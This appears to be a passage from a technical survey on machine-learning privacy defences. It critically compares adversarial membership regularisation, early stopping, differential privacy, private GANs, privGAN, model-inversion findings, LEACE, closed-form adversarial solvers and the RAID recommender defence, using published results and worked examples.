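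Attack tests also cover only the attributes that someone thought to label. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and then applied them to faces of four races. An attacker inferred race from the classifiers' representations with 61% to 62% accuracy, almost the same as when the classifiers had trained on all four races. Adversarial training couldn't have prevented this, because every training face had the same race label and a training attacker would have had nothing to learn.

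## Protecting training data with membership games and private GANs

A developer who wants to hide membership already knows which records the model trained on, so they don't need to choose an attribute or collect labels for it. Membership can be as sensitive as gender or race. In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) give the example of a hospital's training set, where being in the data reveals that a person was once a patient there.

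Models leak membership mainly because they overfit. A classifier tends to be more accurate and more confident on records it trained on than on new ones, so anyone who can query it can look for that difference.

### The membership game

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, trained a classifier against an attacker that looks for exactly this difference. The attacker $h$ sees the classifier's predicted probabilities for a record, along with the record's correct label, and outputs the probability that the record was in the training set. To learn this, it needs examples of both kinds. The training set $D$ supplies the members, and a separate *reference set* $D'$ from the same population supplies the non-members. The attacker's gain is

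$$G(h) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log h\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D'}\big[\log(1-h)\big],$$

which is its cross-entropy loss with the sign flipped. The classifier $f$ then solves

$$\min_f\Big(L_D(f) + \lambda\,\max_h G(h)\Big).$$

This is the earlier objective with the classifier's predictions in place of the representation. Each round has two parts:

1. The attacker trains for $k$ updates. Each update uses one batch of members and one equally large batch of reference records.
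2. The classifier takes one step on a fresh batch of members, lowering its own loss plus $\lambda\log h$.

The second step uses no reference records, so the game works mostly by making predictions on members resemble predictions on non-members. As in the toy game, the classifier gets almost no gradient from the members that the attacker identifies most confidently, and the objective rewards it for overshooting, so that members look even less like members than real non-members do.

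The reference set uses up records that the developer could have used to train the classifier. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records that the classifier sorts into 100 types of customer, Nasr and colleagues trained on 20,000 records and used another 20,000 as the reference set. With only 1,000 reference records, their test attacker was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 51.6% with all 20,000. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk in Membership Inference by Convex-Concave Loss*, had to divide their data into five parts instead of four when they tested defences of this kind.

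The game is also slow. The attacker for Purchase100 has about 0.8 million weights and the classifier about 1.3 million, so the attacker is larger than the tiny network assumed in the earlier compute example. By the same rule of thumb for forward and backward passes, a round with $k=1$ takes about three times the computation of an ordinary training step.

### What the convergence argument assumes

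Nasr and colleagues argue that this procedure eventually reaches the equilibrium, where the best attacker can only guess. They rely on a convergence result from the original GAN paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. That result assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and that each generator step improves the generated distribution directly.

The membership game meets neither condition of the proof. The attacker gets $k$ updates per round, which isn't enough to reach an optimum, and the classifier changes the distribution of its predictions only indirectly, through its weights. The second condition matters because the proof relies on the criterion being convex in the distribution, and it isn't convex in a neural network's weights. Without these conditions, training can fail to converge, as in the Dirac-GAN, where the two players circle the solution forever.

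The argument has a second gap. Nasr and colleagues compare classifiers that all have the same classification loss on the training set, and conclude that the best of them gives members and non-members the same distribution of predictions. But such a classifier may not exist. If the shared training loss is lower than the loss any of these classifiers achieves on new records, the two distributions have to differ, and an attacker who sees the prediction and the correct label can exploit the difference.

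Their training curves for Purchase100 level off, which they take as evidence of an equilibrium. But the curves would also level off if the attacker had simply stopped improving, so this doesn't show that a better attacker would fail.

### The original results, checked against a trivial attack

The published results look strong. On Purchase100, the test attacker's accuracy fell from 67.6% to 51.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the model's accuracy on new records fell only from 80.1% to 76.5%.

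A very simple attack makes it possible to check these figures. It labels a record a member if the classifier gets it right and a non-member otherwise. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*, give its expected accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members:

$$\frac{1 + \text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}}{2}.$$

The table's last column applies this formula to the accuracies that Nasr and colleagues published. The other columns are their results. Texas100 contains hospital records, and AlexNet and DenseNet are image classifiers. Each cell shows the figure without the defence and then with it.

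| Model | Test accuracy | Reported attack | Trivial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 80.1% → 76.5% | 67.6% → 51.6% | 60.0% → 57.9% |
| Texas100 | 51.9% → 47.5% | 63.0% → 51.0% | 64.9% → 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 44.7% → 43.6% | 53.2% → 50.7% | 77.2% → 61.4% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 70.6% → 67.6% | 54.5% → 51.0% | 64.7% → 56.4% |

The trivial attack does better than the neural network attack in seven of the eight cases. The clearest case is the undefended AlexNet model. It classified 99% of its training images correctly but only 44.7% of new ones, yet the neural network attack scored only 53.2%.

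The scoring method may explain part of this. Nasr and colleagues define attack accuracy as the average probability that the attacker assigns to the right answer, so an attacker that was always right but only 60% sure would score 60%. On the defended Purchase100 model, an attacker that knew only whether the model's prediction was correct, and gave well-calibrated probabilities, would score 52.3% by this definition, but would be right 57.9% of the time if it had to answer yes or no. On the undefended AlexNet model, the same attacker would score 68% even by this definition, so the network attacker must also have been poor.

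The results for different values of $\lambda$ have the same problem. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 on Purchase100 cut the reported attack's accuracy from 67.6% to 57.0%, but the trivial attack's accuracy stayed at about 60% because the gap between training and test accuracy hardly changed. At $\lambda=10$, the trivial attack's accuracy falls to 53.1%, but test accuracy also drops to 70.1%.

### Early stopping does as well

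Song and Mittal retested the defence with attacks that need no neural network. Each attack computes one number from the classifier's prediction and compares it with a threshold. To choose the thresholds, the attacker trains a *shadow model*, a copy of the classifier trained on similar data with the same defence. The attacker knows which records the shadow model trained on, and for each class picks the threshold that best separates those records from others.

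One attack uses the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, $p_y$. Another uses a modified entropy:

$$-(1-p_y)\log p_y - \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\log(1-p_i).$$

Ordinary entropy is zero whenever the classifier assigns all the probability to one class, even a wrong one. The modified version is zero only if that class is correct, and it grows without limit as the probability of a wrong class approaches 1.

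Song and Mittal also added *early stopping*, a baseline that earlier work had left out. Early stopping ends ordinary training sooner, so the model memorises less. They saved the undefended model after every pass through the data and picked a version about as accurate as the defended one.

| Model | Test accuracy | Network attack (Nasr and colleagues) | Best threshold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100, no defence | 80.9% | 67.6% | 67.1% |
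| Purchase100, membership game | 76.6% | 51.6% | 59.5% |
| Purchase100, early stopping | 76.4% | not tested | 59.2% |
| Texas100, no defence | 52.3% | 63.0% | 67.8% |
| Texas100, membership game | 46.4% | 51.0% | 58.6% |
| Texas100, early stopping | 47.9% | not tested | 59.5% |

The game reduced leakage from about 67% to about 59%, but ending training early reduced it about as much. On Purchase100, the game's model and the early-stopped model have nearly the same test accuracy and leak almost equally. On Texas100, the game's model leaks 0.9 points less and is 1.5 points less accurate. These results give no reason to think that the attacker did more than reduce the classifier's overfitting. Early stopping also requires no reference set or choice of $\lambda$, and it takes less computation than ordinary training.

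The evidence covers two datasets of yes-or-no features and one value of $\lambda$ for each. The game might beat early stopping on other data or with a stronger penalty, but a developer would have to show that by comparing the two at equal test accuracy.

Nasr and colleagues also compared the game with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. They reported that the penalty matched the game's privacy only when test accuracy fell to 32.1%. That comparison now looks different because it took the attack accuracy against the game to be close to 50%. The mildest L2 penalty they tried limited their network attacker to 60% accuracy and raised test accuracy from 80.1% to 81.3%. The threshold attacks might do better against that model, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but the L2 penalty may well have been the better choice.

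### When an attacker needs to be sure

These figures are all averages over members and non-members, so they can overstate or understate the privacy risk. On the defended Purchase100 model, for example, the trivial attack flags 93% of members but also 77% of non-members. If half the records are members, only 55% of the flagged records were in the training set, which would rarely be enough to act on.

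Now suppose another attack flags only 1% of members and 0.1% of non-members. With 20,000 people in each group, it flags 200 members and 20 non-members, so about 91% of the people it flags are members. The defence has failed for those 200 members, even though the attack's average accuracy of 50.45% looks harmless.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue for reporting the share of members that an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate. For each record, their attack trains many shadow models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model's confidence on that record fits better. High confidence on an unusual record is strong evidence that the model was trained on it, but means little on an ordinary record because any model would be confident about it.

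The 59.5% from the threshold attacks is therefore a lower bound, and it doesn't show how exposed the most unusual people are. Song and Mittal found that in undefended models the risk varies a lot between records, and that an attacker can target only the riskiest ones. The membership game reduces the attacker's average gain and isn't designed to protect those records. The attacker used in training is given only the prediction and the label, so it can't learn which records are hard to predict for a model that wasn't trained on them.

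### A guarantee for each record

*Differential privacy* protects every record to the same degree, and it doesn't depend on anyone's attacker. Take two datasets that differ by one person's record. A randomised training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any such pair $D_1$ and $D_2$ and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_1)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_2)\in S] + \delta.$$

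A small $\varepsilon$ means that adding or removing one person barely changes the chance of any outcome. Let $S$ be the set of models for which an attacker would answer "member". The definition then limits every membership attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet:

$$\text{share of members found} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false-positive rate} + \delta.$$

At $\varepsilon=1$, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most about 0.27% of members. At $\varepsilon=10$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 22,000, so the limit is above 100% and therefore useless. Models trained at $\varepsilon=10$ may still resist real attacks quite well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

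Developers usually get this guarantee with *DP-SGD*, a noisy version of gradient descent. At each step, it computes a separate gradient for every record in the batch, shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed size, sums the gradients and adds random noise. The size limit bounds each person's influence, and the noise hides any influence that remains. Each step uses some of a fixed privacy budget, which limits the number of steps.

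### Private GANs

With a private GAN, a developer can share generated records in place of real ones. Only the discriminator uses the real records directly, so only its updates need noise. The generator gets information about those records only through the discriminator, and computing something from a differentially private result can't weaken the privacy guarantee.

Adding noise to the training of only one network upsets the balance between the two. *Private GANs, Revisited* (Bie, Kamath and Zhang, 2023) measured this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Without noise, the discriminator could tell real from generated digits about 60% of the time. With noise and one discriminator step per generator step, its accuracy dropped to 50% at the start of training and never recovered, so the generator was learning from a discriminator that did no better than chance.

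To fix this, Bie and colleagues gave the discriminator more training steps. The table shows their results on MNIST, with $\varepsilon=10$ for the private models. The last column shows how accurately a classifier trained only on generated digits labels real ones. Bie and colleagues quote the figures for the diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps, from a separate study by Dockhorn and colleagues.

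| Generator | Discriminator steps per generator step | FID (lower is better) | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, not private | 1 | 3.4 | 97.0% |
| GAN, not private | 10 | 8.3 | 91.3% |
| Private GAN | 1 | 205.3 | 40.3% |
| Private GAN, best noise level | 1 | 127.1 | 57.5% |
| Private GAN | 50 | 18.5 | 93.0% |
| Private GAN, larger batches | adaptive | 12.8 | 95.1% |
| Private diffusion model | none | 5.0 | 97.3% |

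Extra discriminator steps made the ordinary GAN worse, so they helped the private GAN only by making up for the noise. Another experiment supports this explanation. Bie and colleagues trained a GAN without noise, saved it at three points and continued training from each with noise. With few discriminator steps, the images deteriorated. With 50 steps, the discriminator stayed about as accurate as in ordinary training and the images continued to improve.

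The privacy budget allowed 450,000 discriminator steps, however the developer divided them among generator updates. The generator got 450,000 updates with one inner step per update, 9,000 with 50, and only 2,250 with 200, which was too few for it to finish learning. More inner steps therefore reduce the total computation here, but they also give the generator less time to train. Too few inner steps waste the privacy budget. With 10 per update, the GAN produced its best images after 50,000 discriminator steps, then began producing near-copies of the same few digits.

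The best number of discriminator steps varied a lot with the noise level and batch size, so Bie and colleagues let it adapt. Training starts with one discriminator step and moves to 2, 5, 10 and higher whenever the discriminator's accuracy on generated images falls below a threshold. Checking accuracy on generated images uses none of the privacy budget, whereas checking it on real images would. This rule did better than a much larger search for a fixed number. Such a search can also leak more than the stated $\varepsilon$ suggests, because $\varepsilon$ normally covers a single run rather than a choice among many runs on the same private data.

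Private GANs have a major advantage over the membership game because their discriminator doesn't act as a privacy attacker. If the generator and discriminator fall out of balance, the images get worse but the privacy guarantee still holds. In the membership game, if the attacker falls behind, the defence looks stronger while it gets weaker.

### privGAN

Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues (2020) considered the images from earlier private GANs too poor to be useful, so in *PrivGAN* they used an adversary instead of noise. privGAN splits the training data at random into $N$ parts and trains a separate generator and discriminator on each. Another network, the privacy discriminator, guesses which generator produced an image, and the generators are trained to make it guess wrong. If one generator memorised its own part of the data, its images would differ from the others' and the privacy discriminator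 could identify it.

With ideal discriminators, the generators minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{JSD}(p_i\,\|\,g_i) + \frac{N\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{JSD}(g_1,\dots,g_N),$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, $p_i$ is the distribution of part $i$ of the data, and $g_i$ is the distribution of generator $i$'s images. The first term rewards each generator for matching its own part, and the second rewards all of them for matching one another.

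This does not guarantee any individual's privacy, and Mukherjee and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work. Suppose two generators produce the same images, except that the first outputs an exact copy of one person's photograph 1% of the time. The divergence between them is only about 0.005 bits, so the penalty is tiny even though the first generator exposes that person's photograph. Differential privacy with $\delta=10^{-5}$ rules this out, because a generator that couldn't have produced the photograph without that person's record in the training data can produce it with probability at most $10^{-5}$ when the record is included.

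Mukherjee and colleagues report that privGAN resisted several membership attacks with a negligible loss in the usefulness of its images. One attack achieves the best possible accuracy for anyone who sees only the discriminators' scores, so it is stronger than a trained attacker with the same information. It doesn't cover attacks on the generated images themselves, so they separately tested one of those, which compares two groups of images to infer which group the generator trained on.

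privGAN needs a warm-up too. The privacy discriminator first trains for 50 epochs to tell the parts of the real data apart, then stays frozen for 100 epochs while the generators learn. Without the frozen phase, the combined loss swung widely at first and then settled. After 200 epochs on MNIST, the losses were much the same whichever schedule the team used, so in this case the warm-up saved time without changing the result.

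### Newer comparisons of private generators

Recent tests have compared many generators, but none of the results below includes privGAN. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025), a survey, notes that such defences are specific to one kind of model, which limits their use as other kinds of generator become common.

Among generators with a formal guarantee, GANs are no longer the obvious choice. In the results that Bie and colleagues quote, the private diffusion model beat their best GAN on handwritten digits, with a wider margin at $\varepsilon=1$ (95.3% classifier accuracy against 81.3%). *From Easy to Hard* (2025) improved private diffusion further by training first on simplified images, such as averages of the training images, because noisy training converges slowly. GANs still do well on some measures. *DPImageBench* (2025) tested both kinds of generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs,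 and a private GAN had the highest precision of any method, 0.67. Precision measures how realistic individual images are, so a generator can score well with little variety.

The methods differ less clearly in attack results. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation Using Context-Aware GANs* (2025) reports that attribute inference was right 25% of the time against its own private GAN, 26% against PATE-GAN (an older private design), and 35% against TableGAN. The one-point lead over PATE-GAN is too small to mean much by itself.

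In *Evaluating Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs in Synthetic Smart Grid Data* (2025), a membership attack had an AUC between 0.61 and 0.64 on data from GANs, a diffusion model and a simple method that adds noise, which the paper describes as only slightly above guessing. But the same attack scored only 0.65 on the original data, so by this measure the synthetic data gave very little extra protection.

These averages can also hide a few badly exposed people. *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) used a test better suited to finding them. The test mislabels one training record so that it stands out, then trains pairs of generators, one with the record and one without. The attacker tries to tell from the synthetic data whether a generator was trained on that record.

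### When robustness makes faces easier to recover

Training on adversarial examples, which is also called "adversarial training", can also affect the privacy of training data. The risk here is *model inversion*, in which an attacker uses a trained model to reconstruct what it learned about a class. If each class in a face classifier is one person, a successful attack produces a recognisable picture of that person. The attacker starts with the model, not with a representation of a particular photograph.

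Two studies from 2026 used the same basic attack. The attacker has full access to the classifier and an image generator trained on other people's faces. They adjust the generator's input until the classifier classifies the generated face as the target. A separate network then scores the attack by identifying the person in the picture.

In Torp, Smith and Breuer's *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (2026), the success of this attack closely followed how well a classifier resisted adversarial examples. Across 18 classifiers, some undefended and some with one of three inversion defences, a formula based on accuracy on clean and adversarial inputs explained about 95% of the variation in leakage. The formula has five fitted coefficients, which is a lot for 18 data points.

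Their explanation is that some patterns in an image predict the right answer but are invisible to people and easy to disrupt. A classifier that relies on them is fragile, but it also encodes less information about what a face looks like. A robust classifier has to use visible features such as eyes and mouths, which an attacker can reproduce.

To test this, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training. They altered each training image slightly so that the classifier mistook it for a randomly chosen other person, then rewarded the classifier for that mistake. They trained ten classifiers on FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs, five of them this way. The attack succeeded 84% of the time on the ordinary classifiers and 6.5% of the time on those trained in reverse. This is strong evidence that making a classifier fragile can protect it from inversion, but the experiment doesn't show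 that ordinary adversarial training makes inversion easier.

A classifier that had memorised randomly shuffled labels also resisted inversion, because each label covered images of different people and there was no single face to recover. But the classifier would still reveal which images it was trained on. It was right on 99.6% of its training images and 0.1% of new ones, so the trivial membership attack would be right more than 99% of the time.

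In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) tested adversarial training directly. They scored the same reconstructed faces with two networks, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial examples. They also used FaceNet, a separate face-recognition network, to measure how far the faces were from photographs of the real person. The table shows their results on FaceScrub with the standard attack.

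| Classifier | Test accuracy | Recognised by normal scorer | Recognised by robust scorer | FaceNet distance (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.3% | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Mild adversarial training | 92.8% | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Stronger adversarial training | 89.1% | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |

At the stronger setting, adversarial training roughly halved the leak measured by the normal scorer but roughly doubled the leak measured by the robust scorer. On CelebA, the robust scorer again recognised fewer faces from the ordinary classifier (51.8%) than from those with mild (71.3%) or stronger (73.4%) adversarial training. According to FaceNet, the faces from the classifier with mild adversarial training were closest to the real ones, and those from the classifier with stronger training were furthest away.

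Smith and colleagues treat both scorers as fallible. The robust scorer was trained the same way as the robust classifiers, so it may be biased towards the features they use. The normal scorer may miss a likeness a person would see, or respond to patterns nobody would notice. Asking people to identify the faces would be a more direct test.

Even with a stronger attack, whether adversarial training makes inversion easier still depends on who or what has to recognise the face. When Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss function and raised its learning rate tenfold, the normal scorer recognised 96.9% of the faces from the ordinary classifier and 63.2% of those from the most robust one. FaceNet also placed the ordinary classifier's faces closest to the real ones. But the robust scorer recognised 96.0% of the faces from the most robust classifier.

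## Defences that remove the attacker from training

Adversarial training is unstable mainly because the attacker and the encoder learn at the same time. Several defences avoid this by giving the encoder a fixed quantity to minimise. The quantity chosen determines which attackers the defence can stop. Differential privacy also needs no attacker in training, but it limits what a model reveals about any one record, and a person's tastes can still reveal their gender.

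| What replaces the attacker | Attackers the guarantee covers | Does a trained opponent come back? |
|---|---|---|
| A formula or exact solution | Linear ones, or those built on a chosen kernel | No |
| A distance between the groups | All of them at distance zero, otherwise only those whose output changes slowly | No |
| A bound on information | All of them, if the bound is valid | It depends on how the developer estimates the bound |

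### Removing an attribute with a formula

*LEACE* (2023) edits a trained encoder's representations without training the encoder further. It relies on a theorem that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess at the attribute, under cross-entropy or any other convex loss, if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the attribute. LEACE makes these averages equal with the smallest possible edit, measured by mean squared distance.

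Suppose a representation has two numbers and there are four equally common kinds of user.

| Group | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Men | (−1, −2) and (−1, 0) | (0, −1) and (0, 1) |
| Women | (1, −2) and (1, 4) | (0, −3) and (0, 3) |

The men's average starts at (−1, −1) and the women's at (1, 1), so logistic regression would separate the groups easily. For an attribute with two values, the edit is

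$$r(x) = x - c\,\frac{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representation and $c$ is its covariance with the attribute. Here the formula simply subtracts the first number from both. Both averages become (0, 0), and the mean squared change is 2. Flattening the data at right angles to the line between the averages would also make them equal, but the mean squared change would be 4.5.

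A nonlinear attacker can still tell men from women every time by looking at the size of the second number, which is always 1 or −1 for men and 3 or −3 for women. Even a linear rule can work if the attacker doesn't choose it by minimising a convex loss. For example, guessing "woman" whenever the second number exceeds 2 is right 75% of the time.

The formula clearly improves on the game against the attackers it covers. *LEACE* compares it with RLACE, which solves a linear version of the adversarial game by gradient descent. The test was to remove gender from short biographies encoded by the language model BERT. LEACE reduced logistic regression to chance accuracy at predicting gender, and RLACE came close, but LEACE was about 100 times faster. Accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

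The paper conjectures that no practical edit can stop a general nonlinear attacker without damaging the representation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could hold the attribute in encrypted form, and a developer who couldn't decode it wouldn't know what to remove.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the secret LEACE leaves in face representations from four vision models, using 85 pairs of CelebA attributes in which one served as the task and the other as the secret. On new data, linear attackers scored an AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90. A linear attacker always scores exactly 0.5 when tested on the data the developer used to fit LEACE, so that test can't count as evidence of privacy.

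### When the formula removes too much

Equal averages can also be the wrong target. He and colleagues showed this with chest X-rays, where the diagnosis to predict was a collapsed lung and the secret was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

Suppose a linear score for collapsed lungs averages zero for healthy lungs and $d$ for collapsed ones, with or without a tube. The average score is then $0.88d$ for images with a tube and $0.11d$ for the rest. LEACE makes these averages equal, so it lowers the average for images with a tube by $0.77d$ relative to the others. A collapsed lung with a tube then scores almost the same as a healthy lung.

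The AUC of a linear diagnosis model fell sharply, from 0.907 to 0.731, while that of a small neural network fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect tubes with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870.

He and colleagues therefore equalised the averages separately within each diagnosis instead. The linear diagnosis model recovered to 0.865, and the attack stayed at about the same level, 0.767. This method deliberately leaves in the representation whatever the diagnosis reveals about tubes. It suits a hospital whose partners are entitled to the diagnosis, but not one that must hide tubes from people who don't know the diagnosis.

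### Solving the game exactly

A developer can also keep the attacker but make it simple enough to solve in one step. *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* does this for a game where the encoder, task head and attacker are all linear and the losses are squared errors. Even this small game is neither convex nor differentiable in the encoder's weights, but it has an exact solution. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the developer forms the matrix

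$$B = \lambda\, c_s c_s^{\top} - (1-\lambda)\, c_y c_y^{\top},$$

where $c_s$ and $c_y$ are the inputs' covariances with the sensitive attribute and the task label. The best encoder keeps the eigenvectors of $B$ with negative eigenvalues and discards the rest.

The encoders in this example can all be computed without a training run. There are two inputs, with $c_s=(1,0)$ and $c_y=(0.6,0.8)$, and the attribute and the label also have variance 1. An undefended encoder outputs $0.6x_1+0.8x_2$, which explains all the variation in the label and 36% of the variation in the attribute. At $\lambda=0.5$, the one negative eigenvalue is −0.4, and its eigenvector gives the encoder $0.32x_1+0.95x_2$, which explains 90% of the variation in the label and 10% in the attribute. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the encoder keeps only $x_2$, which explains 64% of the variation in the label and none of the variation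 in the attribute.

The paper also gives a kernel version, in which the encoder first passes its input through a fixed nonlinear map. This makes the encoder more flexible, but the attacker in the solution is still linear. On the Adult data, a new neural attacker with 64 hidden units guessed gender correctly 67.4% of the time, no better than always answering "male", and income accuracy was 84.1%. The kernel version did no better there than the linear encoder. Its computation grows with the cube of the number of records, reaching about 27 trillion operations for Adult's 30,163 training records, so large datasets need an approximation.

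In *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2021) extended the use of exactly solved attackers to deep encoders. The encoder is an ordinary neural network, while the attacker and task head are kernel ridge regressors, which predict with a weighted sum of similarities to known examples and are fitted with a penalty on large weights. For each batch, the program solves for both regressors exactly and then updates the encoder by gradient descent. The computation needed to solve for them grows with the cube of the batch size rather than of the dataset size. The paper reports convergence three to five times faster than with the usual adversarial training.

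The toy game from earlier shows why this removes the circling. The encoder outputs $z=wa$, and an ordinary ridge attacker predicts $vz$ with a penalty of $\gamma v^2$. Its best response is $v=w/(w^2+\gamma)$, which leaves it with a loss of

$$\frac{\gamma}{w^2+\gamma}.$$

Now the encoder has a function of $w$ alone to maximise. It peaks at $w=0$ and pulls $w$ back from either side.

However, the penalty lets the encoder hide the attribute from this attacker by shrinking its output, as it can under maximum entropy. With $\gamma=0.01$ and $w=0.01$, the attacker's loss is 0.99 out of a possible 1, yet the sign of $z$ still reveals the attribute every time. So the exact solution holds only for attackers with the same kernel and penalty.

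### Measuring the distance between groups

If men's and women's representations have exactly the same distribution, no attacker can infer gender from them. Distribution matching trains the encoder towards this directly, by adding a distance between the two groups' distributions to its loss.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is a common choice. It compares how similar people are within each group with how similar they are across groups:

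$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b).$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are representations from one group and $b$ and $b'$ from the other. The kernel $k$ is a similarity score such as $e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

Small MMD values are harder to interpret. Suppose every man's representation is 0 and every woman's is 0.1, which makes the two groups easy to tell apart. The squared MMD is about 0.01 out of a maximum of 2 when $\sigma=1$, but almost exactly 2 when $\sigma=0.01$. A developer who picks the wrong $\sigma$ can therefore drive the distance nearly to zero without hiding anything. In effect, choosing $\sigma$ means choosing which attackers to defend against.

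### How RAID works

RAID, the recommender defence by Feng and colleagues, uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far the points of one group have to move to coincide with those of another. *Optimal transport* is the problem of finding the way to move them that covers the least distance. RAID computes a common centre and pulls each group towards it, which avoids comparing every pair of groups.

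Suppose each user's representation is a single number, with men at 0 and 2 and women at 4 and 10. On a line, matching points in order minimises the total squared distance they move, so 0 is paired with 4 and 2 with 10. If the groups are equally large, the centre has points halfway between each pair, at 2 and 6. Moving both groups to the centre hides gender but keeps the lower user in each group distinguishable from the higher one. Shifting each group until both had the same average would leave the women more spread out than the men.

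RAID weights the centre $P^*$ by group size and discourages it from bunching up:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\;\sum_i \lambda_i\, W_2^2(P_i, P) - \tau H(P).$$

$P_i$ is the distribution of group $i$'s representations, $\lambda_i$ is the group's share of users, $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance based on squared movement, and $H$ is the entropy, which is higher when the points are more spread out. The entropy term is meant to prevent collapse.

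Because of the weights, the smaller group moves further. With three men for every woman, the centre in the example is at 1 and 4, so the men move by 1 and 2 and the women by 3 and 6. MovieLens-1M has about 2.5 men for every woman, so the women's representations would move about 2.5 times as far as the men's along a line like this one. The women's recommendations could worsen more than the men's, and an average over all users would largely hide the difference.

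For the first 5 rounds, RAID trains only the recommender, because early representations contain little information about the groups. For the next 15, it also lowers the sum of squared distances to the centre. Recomputing the centre is the slow part, so RAID does it only every fourth round and treats the centre as fixed in between. When Feng's team lengthened this interval from one round to four, the results changed little and training got faster. RAID therefore has a warm-up and a moving target, but the target moves only occasionally and no part of the training is designed to move it away.

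The theoretical guarantee covers every attacker only when the Wasserstein distance between the groups is exactly zero. At any other distance, it covers only attackers whose score changes by at most some fixed amount $L$ per unit of movement in the input, and the groups' average scores can then differ by at most $L$ times the distance. An attacker whose score changes steeply enough could still separate two groups that are very close together.

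### How RAID compares with adversarial training

Feng and colleagues tested both defences on four datasets, with two attributes per dataset and three recommenders, for a total of 24 cases. The adversarial baseline was the method of Ganhör's team, adapted to the new recommenders. The attacker was a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units.

| Average over the 24 cases | Adversarial training | RAID |
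|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the attacker's balanced accuracy | 12.96% | 28.85% |
| Loss of recommendation quality (NDCG) | 14.76% | 6.01% |

The reductions are relative. In absolute terms, the attacker's average balanced accuracy was 0.543 with no defence, 0.472 with adversarial training and 0.386 with RAID. RAID brought the average down to chance, which is about 0.39 because some attributes have three or seven values.

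On the Last.fm music data, adversarial training of a recommender called NCF raised the gender attacker's balanced accuracy from 0.716 to 0.982. Without this case, the adversarial method's average reduction would improve to about 16%. The paper doesn't explain the increase. An encoder can push the groups apart when the training attacker is confidently wrong, which would produce this pattern, but so could a mistake in adapting the method. Leakage also rose in two of the other five Last.fm cases.

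Adversarial training was less effective against attackers that weren't neural networks. It reduced their balanced accuracy by 7.31% on average, compared with 40.79% for RAID. These averages combine gender and age, for which the results were very different. For age, adversarial training made several attacks stronger, and the balanced accuracy of a nearest-neighbour attacker rose from 0.509 to 0.694. The table shows the balanced accuracies for gender on MovieLens-1M.

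| Attacker | No defence | Adversarial training | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 75.0% | 62.6% | 41.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.8% | 59.8% | 42.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 73.1% | 52.9% | 45.6% |
| Decision tree | 63.8% | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| XGBoost (many decision trees) | 71.2% | 57.1% | 53.5% |

The lowest attacker scores under RAID are too far below 50% to indicate strong protection. An attacker that scores 41% would score 59% with its answers reversed, if the pattern holds for new users. For the first four attackers, the average distance from 50% is 6.9 points under adversarial training and 5.6 under RAID. The two defences are much closer by that measure than by the 7.31% and 40.79% figures.

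Many of the neural attacker's scores against RAID are exactly 0.5, or a third for age, which is the score for giving everyone the same answer. Either RAID hid the attribute very well or the attacker failed to learn. The attacker's strong penalty on large weights would have made it hard to magnify small differences. Decision trees don't have that problem, because they use only the order of the values, and they did little better than chance against RAID, so RAID probably did more than shrink the differences.

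A bigger worry is that the adversarial baseline may have been poorly tuned. The paper lists RAID's settings but gives no $\lambda$ for the baseline. Escobedo's team needed a $\lambda$ of 200 or more for a sharp drop in gender leakage on film ratings, so a baseline with a poorly chosen $\lambda$ could easily look as bad as this one.

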